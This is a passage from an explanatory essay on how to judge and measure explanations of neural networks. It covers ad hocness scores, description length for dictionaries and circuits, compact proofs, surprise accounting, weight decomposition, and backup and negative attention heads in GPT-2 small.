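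Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn the idea into a formula:

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

An explanation E can be scored as log₂ Acc(E) − k(E), where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the data researchers used in building it, and k(E) is a measure of its complexity in bits. E is hard to vary if no small edit would raise this score. An added mechanism that makes the data eight times as probable raises the first term by three, so it improves the explanation only if it adds fewer than three bits of complexity.

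The formula captures what is wrong with a patch that explains too little to justify its added complexity, but it has several gaps. One is that an account can be a local maximum, where no small change would improve its score but a completely different account would score far better. This might have been true of the carry account of the network that did clock arithmetic with Fourier transforms.

Ties in the score are also a problem. Replacing Persephone with another goddess with an equally long name leaves the score unchanged, so the myth can count as hard to vary unless the definition requires every edit to lower the score. But that requirement would exclude nearly everything, because replacing a word with an equally long synonym doesn't lower the score either. The definition therefore has to count only edits that change the meaning. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also explain the idea partly in terms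 of success on new data, but Acc(E) measures only the fit to old data.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also apply the idea to sparse autoencoders. Some dictionary entries that are active on an input have little effect on what the larger model does. A researcher could change how strongly those entries are active without noticeably changing the model's behaviour, so the entries are in effect free parameters. Researchers also tend to enlarge the dictionary without clear justification, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard as implicitly ad hoc.

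### A score for ad hocness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also put Schindler's account into mathematical form. Let H be the added hypothesis, E the original explanation and B the background knowledge. H is ad hoc if it makes the awkward data more probable, and if E and B together make H less probable than it would otherwise be. The degree of ad hocness is:

Adhoc = P(H) − P(H|E,B)

P(H) is the probability of the added mechanism by itself, and P(H|E,B) is its probability given the original explanation and the background knowledge. A higher score means the mechanism is more ad hoc. Suppose the probability that the adding model has a memory is initially 0.3. If the network is known to have very little room to store anything, the probability might fall to 0.1, giving a score of 0.2. If networks of this type are known to usually store common examples, it might rise to 0.6, giving a score of −0.3. So far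 the formula gives sensible results.

| Addition | P(H) | P(H given E and B) | Adhoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memory, in a network with little room for one | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A memory, in a network of a type that usually has one | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| A memory that holds one answer and releases it only for 21 + 34 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| A memory, when E and B have no bearing on it | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

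The third case is a blatant rescue, but its score is close to zero. P(H|E,B) cannot be negative, so the score can never exceed P(H). An addition that was very improbable from the start can't become much less probable, so the formula rates it as barely ad hoc.

The last row conflicts with Schindler's account, on which the formula is based. Schindler requires only that theory and background knowledge give no good reason to believe the addition. The formula requires that they give reason to disbelieve it, so an addition they have no bearing on scores zero. Ptolemy's stipulation about Mercury and Venus seems to be such an addition, since the rest of his system gave no reason for or against it. The formula would not classify it as ad hoc, even though it is one of Schindler's clearest examples.

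Dividing P(H|E,B) by P(H) would help. The four results would be about 0.33, 2, 0.1 and 1, and the blatant rescue would score worst. Any hypothesis that didn't score clearly above 1 would count as unsupported. But a hypothesis whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 would get a high ratio of 10 while remaining very improbable, so stating both probabilities is more informative. Even then, the meaning of P(H) is unclear, because nobody can estimate how probable a memory is in a neural network while ignoring all background knowledge about neural networks. Other measures have problems too. Votsis admits in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within* that the measure he proposes is impractical as it stands.

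### Four diagnoses

Before testing an added mechanism, a researcher should ask whether the exceptions require one. When a single account fails in some cases, the failure has at least four possible explanations.

The account may be false. If the adding model never used columns, the supposed carry signal should fail its tests even on ordinary sums. For instance, the model might still answer 42 for 27 + 15 after the signal is ablated. Adding a memory to the account would then improve its fit, but its main claim would still be wrong.

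Or the account may be true over a narrower range than the researcher claimed. The model might add most numbers column by column but have learned no reliable method for numbers that were rare in training. The exceptions would then cluster at the edge of the range, and the researcher can fix this by stating where the account stops applying. Newton's law of gravity is a mixed case, because it is strictly false but its predictions get closer to Einstein's farther from the sun, so it still works well for Uranus.

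Third, the account may be at the wrong level of description. "Carry a one when the column reaches ten" describes an algorithm, but the network has to implement it with imprecise numbers. If the carry signal is weak when a column comes to exactly ten, the model may sometimes miss the carry. Explaining this error requires including the strength of the signal, but not adding a part to the algorithm. A wrong answer may also come from outside the network, if the software that picks its words occasionally picks an unlikely one.

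Adding a mechanism is the right response only if the system really has several parts. If the model has both columns and a memory, each should have effects that the other cannot produce, and a researcher should be able to disturb one while the other keeps working.

These diagnoses can be combined. A network may have two mechanisms, with the column account false of both.

### Five tests for an addition

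An added mechanism is more likely to be real if independent evidence supports it, if it leads to a new prediction that comes true, or if selective damage can disable either it or the first mechanism while sparing the other. It is also more likely to be real if adding it shortens the whole description, or if a fair attempt to derive the exceptions from the first mechanism fails. Each of these signs can mislead, so none is decisive.

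Independent evidence is evidence other than the errors that prompted the addition. For the memory, it could be a set of activations that are stronger for sums that occurred more often in training, including sums the model gets right. But people who expect to find something often believe they have found it. There were many apparent sightings of Vulcan after Le Verrier announced it, and in 1878 two experienced astronomers independently reported seeing an unknown planet near the sun during an eclipse. The positions they reported did not match, and a critic argued that they had seen known stars.

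A new prediction is most useful when it would probably fail if the addition were wrong. Suppose the model gets 1% of all sums wrong, and the colleague uses the training data to name 20 sums that the memory should disturb. If these picks were no better than random, the model would have less than a 2% chance of getting two or more of them wrong. Merely predicting more errors would prove nothing. Even a precise prediction can succeed partly by luck. Le Verrier greatly overestimated Neptune's distance from the sun, and critics later suggested that he got its direction right partly because of where the planets happened to be in their orbits at the time.

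Selective damage tests whether the proposed parts are separate. If they are, ablating the memory should correct the answer to 21 + 34 and leave the answers to uncommon sums unchanged. The evidence is stronger if damaging the columns also leaves the memory intact, a pattern known as a double dissociation. But ablation can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so the resulting errors may come from the disturbance. Other components may also compensate for the loss, so that a real mechanism appears to do nothing.

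One test accepts an added mechanism only if it makes the overall description shorter, which penalises a memory that needs a separate rule for every error. This test can mislead because the result depends on what the description takes for granted, and because a short description of the network's answers may not match how the network produces them.

The remaining test is to try seriously to derive the exceptions from the first mechanism. Column addition would give the wrong answer 57 for 21 + 34 if the model misread 21 as 23. A researcher who hadn't thought of this might assume too soon that the model had memorized the answer. If misreading is the cause, the model should answer 58 for 21 + 35. If it answers 56, the derivation fails unless something makes the model misread 21 only next to 34, and adding that condition makes the first mechanism ad hoc instead. A failed derivation doesn't prove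 that a second mechanism exists, because the theory may be inadequate or the researcher may have missed a way to derive the exception. Astronomers couldn't derive Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds per century from Newton's law and the known planets because Newton's law was inaccurate, not because a planet was missing.

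## How can the simplicity of an explanation of a network be measured?

One way to test an added mechanism is to check whether it shortens the whole description. This requires measuring the explanation and its failures in the same unit, usually bits.

Suppose a sender wants to give all of a network's answers to someone who has the inputs but not the network. The sender could transmit every answer separately, or transmit a rule that gives most of them and a list of the cases it gets wrong. The second method is called a two-part code, and its length is the number of bits in the rule plus the number in the list. According to the minimum description length principle (MDL), the best explanation is the one with the shortest total length.

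Suppose a network answers yes or no to 10,000 inputs, so that marking an answer as wrong is enough to correct it. If a rule misses a fraction p of the cases, listing the misses takes about 10,000 × H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p), the entropy, is the average number of bits per case needed to say whether the case is a miss. Here are three accounts of the network:

| Account | Bits to state it | Misses | Bits to list the misses | Total |
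|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 100 | 300 | 1,944 | 2,044 |
| The rule and a useful second mechanism | 250 | 50 | 454 | 704 |
| The rule and a nearly useless second mechanism | 250 | 290 | 1,894 | 2,144 |

Each second mechanism takes 150 bits to state. The useful one shortens the list by 1,490 bits, for a net reduction of 1,340, while the nearly useless one shortens it by only 50 and so makes the total 100 bits longer. Around this error rate, each miss that a mechanism removes shortens the list by about five bits, so a 150-bit mechanism has to remove about 30 of the 300 misses to offset its own length.

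The adding model's answers are numbers, so a correction also has to give the model's actual answer. That takes up to 7.6 more bits, because there are 198 possible wrong answers between 0 and 198. Removing a miss then saves more than 12 bits, so a memory for common sums that adds 150 bits to the explanation would offset them by removing about 12 misses.

The weak point of this calculation is the number of bits needed to state the mechanism. At eight bits per character, 150 bits hold only 18 characters. In a language with a single word for "memory for common sums", the colleague's addition takes very few bits, while in a language that has to define memories from scratch it may take thousands. The lengths of a description in two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most the fixed length of a program that translates between them, but that length can easily exceed 150 bits. A fair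 comparison therefore requires choosing the language before anyone knows which account is shorter in it.

More data makes the choice of language matter less. With 100,000 cases and the same error rates, even the nearly useless mechanism would save about 504 bits, more than the 150 needed to describe it. But the adding model has only 10,000 possible inputs, so the choice of language can still determine whether a mechanism is worth including.

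A two-part code for a network's answers can't distinguish between mechanisms that give the same answers, so researchers who want to compare mechanisms also have to describe something inside the network.

### Dictionaries measured in bits

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders usually try to make them accurate and sparse, meaning that few dictionary entries are active at a time. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed counting bits instead. They imagine a sender who transmits a network's activations by sending the dictionary once and then, for each token (a word or piece of a word), the active entries and their strengths. The cost per token is at most about

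L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

where L₀ is the number of active entries, B is the number of bits used for each strength, and D is the number of entries in the dictionary. Identifying one entry out of D takes log₂ D bits. Making the dictionary larger can therefore reduce the number of active entries while making each one more expensive to name.

Ayonrinde and colleagues applied this formula to a published dictionary for one layer of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The dictionary has 25,000 entries, of which 65 are active on a typical token. With seven bits per strength, that comes to 1,405 bits per token, against 5,376 bits for sending the layer's 768 activations directly. The sparsest possible dictionary would have a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that only one is ever active. They give its description length as 13,993 bits, but that figure comes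 from multiplying the two terms in the brackets. Adding them, as the formula requires, gives about 2,006 bits. This is still more than the ordinary dictionary needs, but the gap is much smaller.

The formula leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary, which become negligible per token if the sender transmits enough tokens. At seven bits per number, the GPT-2 dictionary would take about 134 million bits, and using it instead of sending the raw activations would save that many after about 34,000 tokens. The dictionary with an entry for every sequence could never save as many bits as it takes to send, since it would have more entries than there are atoms in the universe. The comparison also favors the ordinary dictionary, because it recovers only 93% of the variation in the activations while the other two methods lose nothing. To compare dictionaries fairly, Ayonrinde and colleagues first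 fix how much error they will tolerate and then choose the shortest description within that limit.

They tested this on images of handwritten digits by training autoencoders of different sizes and sparsities to the same accuracy and counting the bits for each. Small dictionaries with many active entries broke the digits into dots and fragments, while very large, sparse ones contained nearly whole digits copied from the data. Choosing by sparsity alone would have favoured the large dictionaries, but the shortest description came from one in between, whose entries looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

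Counting bits also gives a rule for when to add an entry to a dictionary. Suppose two features, A and B, are each present on 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one entry for each feature, or separate entries for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-entry dictionary is always sparser, because inputs with both features activate one entry instead of two. But if A and B occur independently, it needs about 0.95 bits per input and the two-entry dictionary needs 0.94, so the extra entry doesn't shorten the description. If they occur together on 8% of inputs, the three-entry dictionary needs 0.69 bits and the two-entry dictionary still needs 0.94, so the extra entry is worth adding. This rule could limit feature splitting, in which larger dictionaries divide a feature into ever narrower versions.

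A short code can be unreadable, as a zip file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that the explanation of several active features be roughly the sum of the explanations of each one. This rules out codes in which the meaning of an entry depends on which other entries are active. It still allows some structure, such as a code in which "bird" can appear only after "animal", which saves bits although it makes more entries active.

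The bit count depends on the error tolerance, the precision of the strengths and the form of the code. In the 2024 experiments, Ayonrinde and colleagues used bits to choose between dictionaries only for the handwritten digits, and the GPT-2 figures were an illustration. Their method also requires training many autoencoders before choosing one, which takes a lot of compute for large models. In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi still listed simplicity among the qualities that interpretability methods often neglect. Sharkey, who co-wrote the 2024 work, has since helped apply description length to weights.

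### The length of a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured an explanation by how much it shortens a proof about the network's performance. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, each with about 8,300 weights and different random starting values. Each network received a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

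The networks do this with a single attention head, a component that sets how much each input item contributes to the result. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is one smaller, then copies what it attends to. If the input is 12, 50, 30, 7, nearly all the weight goes to 50.

Each proof consists of a program, the verifier, that calculates a score from a network's weights, and a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the score never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The score is therefore a guaranteed minimum for that network's accuracy. The argument is short compared with the record of the verifier's run, so the number of arithmetic operations in the run serves as the length of the proof.

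At one extreme, the verifier can try all 64⁴ sequences, about 17 million, and find the exact accuracy. At the other, a proof can state that the accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no work. Understanding the network makes it possible to do better than a compromise between these two. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies, including the following:

| What the verifier checks | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
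|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 99.92% | about 140 trillion | about 1 billion |
| Only sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 95.3% | about 34 million | about 16,000 |
| The same, with small numbers grouped together | 70.2% | about 2 million | about 8,000 |

The second proof uses the way the head combines its inputs. If the network gives the right answer on certain simple sequences containing only the largest number, the last number and one other, it must also give the right answer on sequences that mix them. The third proof uses the fact that a number's weight depends almost entirely on its size. The verifier can then treat all sufficiently small numbers as a group and assume each such group behaves as badly as its worst member.

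Unexplained dimensionality is the number of values someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour completely, if the explanation is right about the network's structure. The first proof assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 output scores unexplained for each of 17 million sequences, or about a billion values. Gross and colleagues found that, across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer values unexplained.

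The shorter proofs also gave weaker guarantees, partly because their explanations were less faithful. Some proofs treat the attention scores as a single pattern that rises with the size of the number. This pattern is strongly dominant in all the networks, but the proofs gave better guarantees for the networks where it was more dominant. An inaccurate explanation can therefore give a weaker guarantee than an accurate one even when its proof is just as short.

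But a weak guarantee can also come from weak mathematics. To bound the sum of two effects, a proof can add the worst case of each, even if the two worst cases can't occur together. Gross and colleagues used an algebraic trick to tighten such bounds. Without it, the third proof's guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9%, although the explanation of the network was the same.

Gross and colleagues found it harder to handle noise, the small leftover effects that no explanation covers. In the real network these effects mostly don't reinforce each other, but a proof has to hold even for the worst combination. When the researchers simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the error the proof had to allow for became orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

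The length of a proof depends on the claim being proved, here accuracy on random sequences, and on which mathematical facts the proof can use. The method began with one-layer networks that read four numbers, the most for which checking every sequence was feasible. Other researchers have since used such proofs to check an account of how networks learn group operations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the approach promising because it reflects many of the qualities of a good explanation. But the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the AI safety organisation that funded the project, does not think that provable guarantees will work for large neural networks.

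### Surprise accounting

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes an alternative to proof, which ARC calls a heuristic explanation. A researcher assumes that stray effects are unrelated until someone points out a connection, rather than proving that they don't combine badly. Mathematicians reason this way when they estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, which nobody has proved. Gabriel Wu, a visiting researcher, wrote a heuristic explanation for the network that finds the largest of four numbers, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees from the proofs. The disadvantage is that a heuristic estimate can be wrong.

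To measure how good such an explanation is, ARC proposes surprise accounting:

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the free choices, or coincidences, in the explanation. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be to someone who knew only the explanation. Both are in bits, so they can be added, unlike the length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee, which are in different units.

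ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. It contains AND gates, which output TRUE if both their inputs are true, OR gates, which need only one, and NOT gates, which reverse their input. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. An explanation can mention more and more of its structure:

| Structure included in the explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
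|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the arrangement of the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the arrangement of the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing that the final gate is an OR makes the result much less surprising. The circuit's two halves feed into this gate. The NOT gates make the halves tend to have opposite outputs, and the AND and OR gates ensure that they always do. One of the two must then be TRUE, so the final gate always outputs TRUE.

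Including the NOT gates in the explanation takes 15 bits and saves 15.08. If it had taken even one bit more, a researcher who judged each addition separately would have rejected it, although it is part of the complete explanation. The same can happen with a two-part code. An added mechanism that saves fewer bits than it takes may still be real if its benefit depends on another mechanism that nobody has found yet.

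A two-part code for the circuit's outputs would just contain the rule "always TRUE", which is short and has no exceptions. But that rule doesn't explain why this arrangement of gates always gives TRUE. Surprise accounting requires that explanation, so it comes closer to measuring an explanation of the mechanism.

If a network has memorised facts, ARC accepts a table of those facts as a good enough explanation, as long as no other explanation has a lower total surprise. The adding model's supposed memory could also qualify, provided that no general rule explains the same errors with lower total surprise.

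The weakness is again the choice of background. Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes one bit if the only alternative was an AND, but four bits if it could have been any of the 16 two-input gates. There is no agreed list of alternatives for the parts of a trained network. ARC also suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. This comparison is easy to make for a hand-designed circuit but much harder for a trained network.

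ARC's 2024 demonstrations were the circuit and Wu's heuristic explanation of the small transformer. Its longer-term plan was for a computer to search for explanations by minimising total surprise while a network trains. ARC is still working towards such mechanistic explanations. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director describes finding these explanations and using them to detect misaligned behaviour as his main focus for six months, and calls the project an ambitious bet.

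### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

A dictionary describes a network's activations, but the network stores what it has learned in its weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore split the weights themselves into parts. Each part has one number for every weight in the network. They argue that the parts are the network's mechanisms if they are faithful (they add up to the original weights), minimal (any one input needs as few of them as possible) and simple (each contains as little machinery as possible).

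All three conditions are necessary. The whole network, taken as one part, is faithful and minimal but not simple. A list of single neurons is faithful and fairly simple but not minimal, because a typical input would need a great many of them. Faithfulness requires more than reproducing the network's outputs, because different weights can produce the same outputs.

For example, a network may store the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. Braun and colleagues would count this as a single mechanism if changing those weights together affects the output only when the network uses the fact. Similarly, if the adding model has a memory for common sums, the memory's weights should form one or more parts that matter for those sums and that a researcher can remove without affecting other sums.

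One method of splitting a network into parts measures the simplicity of each part by its rank. A rank-one matrix reads activations along one direction and writes its result along another, and a higher-rank matrix is a sum of several rank-one matrices. Training penalises parts that have a high rank or span many layers. In three toy networks whose mechanisms were known in advance, the method recovered those mechanisms with only small errors. But each part takes up as much memory as the whole network, which makes the method impractical for language models.

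*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation this requires by giving each part a rank of one and confining it to one layer. It also introduced causal importance, a score between 0 and 1 for how necessary a part is for processing a given input. During training, the method weakens parts by random amounts, with a higher limit for parts with lower scores. If a score of 0 is correct, weakening the part by any amount should leave the output unchanged. However, the method splits any mechanism that has a higher rank or spans several layers into pieces, which researchers then have to group.

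In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) extended the method to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Random weakening can miss some failures. For instance, two parts may cancel each other out, so that removing both does no harm but removing either one alone does. The new version therefore also searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant parts whose weakening does the most damage, and trains the parts to withstand it. The procedure could use up to 38,912 parts but used only about 10,000, with an average of 205 per token.

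The decomposition is far from a complete account of the model. With all the parts switched on, the reconstructed model predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training. With only the parts marked as important for each token, it did as well as the original had after between 8 and 12%. The parts withstood a brief search for damaging combinations moderately well, but a search eight times as long broke the reconstruction completely. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey argue that a faithful decomposition need not withstand every possible attack, but this leaves open how much it should withstand.

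One of their examples shows how a very short explanation can mislead. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 59%. They found six parts of the model that were enough to raise this to 90%. Four carry the information that a princess is female, and the other two respond to the verb "lost". But when the researchers searched for the most damaging way to weaken the parts outside this set, the probability fell below 0.05%. A larger set of 150 parts kept it at 44% in the same kind of test. The six parts are enough to produce the word, but they omit most of what the model does to produce it. Researchers who look for the smallest possible circuit often test it less harshly than this.

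Decomposing a model's weights can also change what counts as one mechanism. The October edition of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes how a language model attends to the most recent tokens. Several attention heads in one layer do this, so counting heads would give several mechanisms, but the decomposition attributes the behavior mainly to a single pair of parts that extend across those heads. An experiment supports the account with fewer mechanisms. When the researchers removed one part of the pair, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had attended strongly to them, while removing other parts of the same kind had hardly any effect.

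Counting was also a problem when they compared their method with transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate a layer's calculation using sparse features. A transcoder feature may write to one layer or several, and the parts and features being compared contain different numbers of weights. They therefore counted in three ways: by active parts in each module, by parts needed to reconstruct a layer, and by active weights. Their method was more accurate at a given count on all three measures. It no longer had a clear advantage when the methods were trained and tested on matching objectives, although it depended less on the choice of objective. They also found that allowing up to four times as many parts did not increase the number their method used, whereas the transcoders kept splitting features.

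The method needs fewer assumptions about a network than a dictionary does, because every combination of parts is a possible setting of the network's own weights. But it still depends on using rank-one matrices as the basic unit and on how strongly the training procedure rewards each desired property. The researchers say they are not confident that these choices are the best ones.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied a related method to much larger models, up to Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion weights. Each of their parts switches on when a feature in a dictionary of activations does, and the parts are trained to reproduce the output of their own weight matrix instead of the output of the whole model. To test whether the parts made sense, they showed a language model four texts in which a part was active and one in which a different part was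 active, and asked it to find the odd one out. In Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, it succeeded 62% of the time for their parts and 20% of the time, no better than guessing, for parts from the method of Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey.

For this comparison, Cao and colleagues decomposed one weight matrix in each model. They also linked parts from attention heads in several layers to retrace a circuit that earlier researchers had found, which is still far from describing a whole model. They left out the requirement that unimportant parts be removable in any combination, because they found it had mixed or negative effects. That requirement had revealed that the six-part explanation of "her" was incomplete. Their parts are easier to interpret in large models, but the method does less to ensure that the parts are separate mechanisms.

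## Do backup components belong in the explanation of a circuit?

If two parts of a circuit can do the same job, removing either one makes no difference while the other is still there. Simplifying the circuit by dropping every part whose removal makes no difference can therefore wrongly drop both. Language models contain such parts, and the best-known case is a circuit in GPT-2 small.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the model finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, Mary. They measured performance by the difference between the two names' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. The correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, and it was the higher of the two in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences.

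In the main part of the circuit, some of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads detect that John occurs twice. Four others, the S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject"), use this to steer attention away from John. Three name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. If this account is right, repeating both names should confuse the model. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence mentioned John instead.

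Some heads did not fit this account. Two of them attended to the correct name and lowered its score. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they help the model hedge its predictions. More surprisingly, when the researchers ablated all three name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads were now supplying the name. They gave the label "backup name movers" to the eight heads with the strongest direct effect after the ablation. The final circuit had 26 heads in seven classes.

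The backup class looked like an ad hoc addition, because Wang and colleagues chose its members by the anomaly they were meant to explain. The eight heads also behaved differently from one another before the ablation. Four behaved like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two copied the subject, John. Wang and colleagues suggested that backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that later layers also compensate for ablated ones in language models trained without dropout.

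### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. F(C) is the average margin when every head outside the circuit C is fixed at its average activity on similar sentences with three unrelated names. M is the whole model, and C∖K is the circuit without the parts in K.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: for every subset K of C, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small.
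- Minimality: for every part v of C, there is some set K of other parts in C for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, and either one alone can produce the right answer. The score is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Removing either head alone doesn't change the model's score. A circuit that contains only A also scores 1, so it looks perfectly faithful. But after removing A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit scores 0 while the model still scores 1 because B works. The circuit's incompleteness is the difference between these two scores, which is 1.

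| Circuit | Faithfulness gap | Worst incompleteness | Minimality score of each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | A: 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | A: 1, B: 1 |
| A, B and the idle head | 0 | 0 | A: 1, B: 1, idle head: 0 |

Only the circuit with both A and B meets all three criteria. B counts as necessary because K can be {A}, and once A is removed, the result depends entirely on B. If K had to be empty, both heads would fail the test, and a researcher who relied on it would remove the whole circuit.

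Completeness often requires adding parts to a circuit, which conflicts with minimality. The whole model is always perfectly faithful and complete, so a researcher can satisfy those two criteria by including everything, although adding only some of the missing parts can make a circuit less faithful. Only minimality limits the circuit's size, and it does so rather weakly. A head passes if it matters for at least one choice of K, and in a circuit of 26 heads there are about 34 million choices for each head.

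The full circuit's margin differed from the model's by 0.46, or 13%. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads differed by only 0.1, so the extra heads did not improve faithfulness on ordinary sentences. But when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes, the smaller circuit diverged clearly from the model and the full one did not. This is modest evidence for the full circuit, because one of those classes was the name movers, whose removal had led the researchers to add the backup heads. Although the backup heads fixed that known failure, a search for the most damaging sets found removals after which the full circuit differed from the model by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin, and the smaller circuit did about as badly.

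Whether the backups belong in the explanation therefore depends partly on what the explanation is for. They can have a minor role in an account of how the intact model arrives at "Mary". But an explanation has to include them if it will be used to predict what happens after disabling the name movers, or to judge from ablations how much the name movers matter.

### How the negative heads lost their category

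McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of the two negative heads, head 10.7, on ordinary web text. They found that if earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the word's score. For example, the earlier layers predict "love" again after "All's fair in love and", and suppressing it can make "war" more likely.

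The researchers tested how much of the head's work copy suppression explains by deleting everything else the head does. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. A simplified calculation from the head's weights also supported the explanation. For 96% of the vocabulary, predicting a word made the head attend most strongly to that same word. For 85%, attending to a word put it among the ten words the head suppressed most.

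Other researchers had separately described "anti-induction" heads, which work against the continuation of a repeated sequence. Head 10.7 ranked first in GPT-2 small for both behaviours. So neither behaviour needs its own category, and the head isn't specialised for finding indirect objects. The evidence for this reduction comes from the weights and from text unrelated to the original puzzle, and the backup class at first had no such evidence. The reduction is still incomplete, because it leaves nearly a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

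Copy suppression also explains part of self-repair, the tendency of a network to lose less than expected when someone ablates an important part. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the correct name's margin and a negative head responds by subtracting 1, leaving a margin of 2. If a researcher ablates the name movers, the negative head has nothing left to suppress, so the margin falls to 0. The loss is 2 rather than 3 because the negative head has stopped subtracting, which can look as if something has repaired a third of the damage. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair in the indirect-object task to the two negative heads.

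They could not reduce the backup heads in the same way. Backup heads raise the score of a name they attend to, and they attend to it less when the name movers predict it. Ablating the name movers therefore makes the backup heads attend to the name more and raise its score further. Unlike copy suppression, this response hardly depended on the part of the name movers' output that directly predicts the correct name. Some other information in that output had to be controlling the backup heads.

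Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied self-repair on the full range of training text and found it imperfect and noisy. They identified two further contributions to it. One is layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size. If ablating a head makes the activations smaller overall, this step magnifies whatever is left. The other is a small number of "anti-erasure" neurons in late layers, which counteract an earlier head's output and do so less when that head is ablated. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single mechanism.

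### Do backup heads switch on?

The word "backup" suggests that a head stays inactive until something fails. That would require a further mechanism, beyond the heads themselves, to detect the failure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no such mechanism is needed, because the heads are already responding to the name movers in the undamaged model.

An ordinary ablation can't settle this, since it compares only two states. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the signal from two of the name movers gradually. They used pairs of sentences with the two names exchanged and mixed the activations from both. At a dose λ of 1 the name movers carry their normal signal, at 0 they favour neither name, and at −1 they carry the signal for the other sentence. A head that waits for failure should contribute a constant amount until the signal drops below some level.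 A head with a standing response should follow a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here E is how much the head contributes to the right answer, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the name movers, and γ is the strength of the coupling. If γ is negative, the head's contribution rises as the name movers' signal weakens.

Ten later heads in the circuit could receive the altered signal. The responses of seven followed a line closely, all with negative γ, and Ahmad and colleagues list five of these heads as backups. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, had by far the strongest coupling, with a γ of −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the strongest backup. Two more backups barely responded. The tenth head, the other negative name mover, first followed a curve, but its response became linear when the researchers also controlled head 10.7, through which it receives much of the signal.

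This is good evidence against a switch that triggers only when the name movers have failed completely, but weaker evidence for an exact straight line. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and tested them at ½ and −½, where they acknowledge that almost any smooth curve would do well. In a related experiment on true and false statements in four larger models, a slight curve predicted the extra doses better than a straight line. A head that switched on just below the normal dose would also be hard to tell from one that had been responding all along.

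Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe backups as dormant, but their measurements also fit a graded response. Before the researchers ablated the name movers, the eight backups together already contributed 0.57 to the margin. Afterward they contributed 1.68, and the total margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The backups' contribution also grew step by step as the researchers removed more of the name movers. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs, the margin dropped by a further 0.57, so the backups were responsible for part of the repair.

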